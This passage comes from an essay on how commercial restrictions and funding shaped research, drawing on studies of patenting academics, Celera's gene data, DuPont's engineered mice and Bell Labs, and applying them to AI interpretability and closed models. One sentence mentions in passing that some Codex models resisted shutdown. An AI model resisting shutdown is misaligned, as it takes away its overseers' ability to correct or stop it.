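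Part of the change came before the patent. Scientists whose recent paper titles most resembled those of patenters were about 40% more likely to apply for a first patent the following year. Azoulay and colleagues think that a promising new line of research often leads to both papers and a patent. If so, scientific opportunity would be a cause of the shift as well as money. Their weighting accounts for this only to the extent that it shows up in publication records. In the published version, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) still say only that patenters "may be shifting" towards commercial questions.

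Patents don't appear to matter much in interpretability, but Azoulay and colleagues suspect that patenting affects research mainly by putting academics in contact with people in companies. Interpretability researchers already have this contact, since they write papers with company staff, attend the same meetings and send students to work at companies. These ties also make an industry co-author a poor sign that a topic is commercial. Comparing the words in paper titles would work better, particularly for researchers before and after they join a company. Even then, a company such as Goodfire may hire people for the topics they already study.

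### Celera's genes

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a study of human genes, Williams (2010) found that restricted access had a larger effect than patenting. The study used the race between the public Human Genome Project and Celera, a private company. The public project released its data within 24 hours. Celera published a draft genome in 2001, but anyone who wanted to use a gene from it commercially had to negotiate a licence until the public project had sequenced the same gene. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data, although they knew it would all be free by 2003.

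Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 spent up to two years under Celera's terms. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others had led to a diagnostic test.

Some of that gap comes from the genes themselves rather than Celera's terms, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones on average. Williams therefore also compared research on the same gene before and after it became public. In another check, she looked only at Celera's genes, of which 1,047 became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it became public, so the two groups should have been similar.

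Across these comparisons, Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%. Genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers each year as those released in 2002. But scientists' knowledge of their links to diseases and other traits stayed about a year behind, so even a short restriction had a lasting effect.

Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, provided they did not redistribute it. Research still fell, which suggests that partial access supports less research than open data does. Most outside researchers have even less access to the activations of closed AI models.

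Geneticists had no substitute for a particular gene, though, while researchers who can't examine Gemini can study hallucinations in Gemma. Closed models are therefore a greater obstacle to questions about one system, such as why some of OpenAI's Codex models resisted shutdown. Delay may also do more harm in AI. A gene is just as interesting after two years, but by the time a developer releases an old model, researchers may need to understand its successor.

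Williams does not claim the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company formed, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought competition was the reason. AI companies likewise restrict access to models that might not exist without commercial money. Williams suggests that a one-off payment might have rewarded Celera without limiting later research. A government could in principle pay a developer to open a model's activations to researchers, though it would probably have to keep paying as new models appeared.

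### DuPont's mice

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) studied the opposite change, in which restrictions suddenly loosened. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for research. OncoMice carried added genes that made them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a single organ. DuPont wanted academics to report their progress every year, limit informal sharing of the mice, and give it a share of any resulting commercial product.

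After years of protest from scientists, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999. These gave academics free licences and removed DuPont's claim on their later discoveries. The non-profit Jackson Laboratory could then distribute the mice openly.

Murray and colleagues counted the citations that 2,223 papers received each year until 2006. Each paper had introduced one or more new mice between 1992 and 1998. The agreements covered about a tenth of the mice. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, which are missing a particular gene. The University of Utah had a patent on the method of making them but never enforced it, so access to those mice did not change. If citations to the papers on DuPont's mice rose by more than citations to the others, the agreements were probably the reason.

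Citations rose by 21% more. The gain was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006, as one would expect if new projects took time to produce papers. The evidence isn't perfect, because only 52 of the mice were Cre-lox and citations to OncoMice had started to rise before the agreement.

The change in who used the mice, and for what, is more relevant to the choice of research questions. Most of the extra citations came from researchers and institutions that had not cited the same mouse before, and many of their papers had keywords that were new to research on that mouse. Restrictive terms had therefore reduced the variety of research as well as the amount. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report in the published version that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements.

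The National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers access to language models in roughly the way the Jackson Laboratory gave them access to mice, but it can't distribute models that developers keep closed. Open access may also affect variety differently. The agreements released more than 200 kinds of mice, whereas free tools such as Gemma Scope encourage interpretability researchers to study the same few models.

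### Bell Labs

Companies don't always narrow the research they pay for. According to Azoulay and colleagues, earlier studies of why companies fund basic research generally found that it complements applied work. The best-known example is Bell Labs, which the American telephone company AT&T set up in 1925.

Several discoveries at Bell Labs came from practical problems. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky was looking for sources of static on long-distance radio calls when he detected radio waves from the Milky Way, which led to radio astronomy. Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used an antenna built for satellite communication and found radiation left over from the Big Bang, a discovery with little commercial value to AT&T.

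Unusual conditions made this possible. AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most of the US telephone system, and regulators let it recover research costs from customers. It did not have to show a quick return, and no competitor could use its discoveries to take its customers. The telephone network was also so large and long-lived that better materials, mathematics or electronics would probably be useful somewhere in it.

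AT&T also had less to gain from secrecy than most companies. A 1956 antitrust settlement made it license its existing patents, mostly free of charge, and kept it out of most other industries. Publishing good science helped justify a monopoly that the government might otherwise have ended. The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and in 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, a later owner of Bell Labs, pulled out of basic physics. This sequence suggests that the monopoly had protected basic research, although much else changed in those 24 years.

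Bell Labs may also give too favourable an impression of corporate science. Most of its staff developed telephone technology, and people remember it because its basic research was so successful. Companies whose basic research led nowhere are much less famous.

Like researchers at Bell Labs, interpretability teams at AI developers have equipment that universities can't afford. Anthropic's researchers can use frontier models, much as Penzias and Wilson could use Bell Labs' antenna. But AI developers compete with one another, so a discovery that competitors can copy is worth less to them than it would have been to AT&T. Goodfire's basic research depends on investors who will eventually want a return.

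Google has large profits from other businesses, so it probably comes closer to AT&T's financial security than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Even so, its interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. A secure income makes long-term research easier to fund, but researchers still have to believe the research will work.
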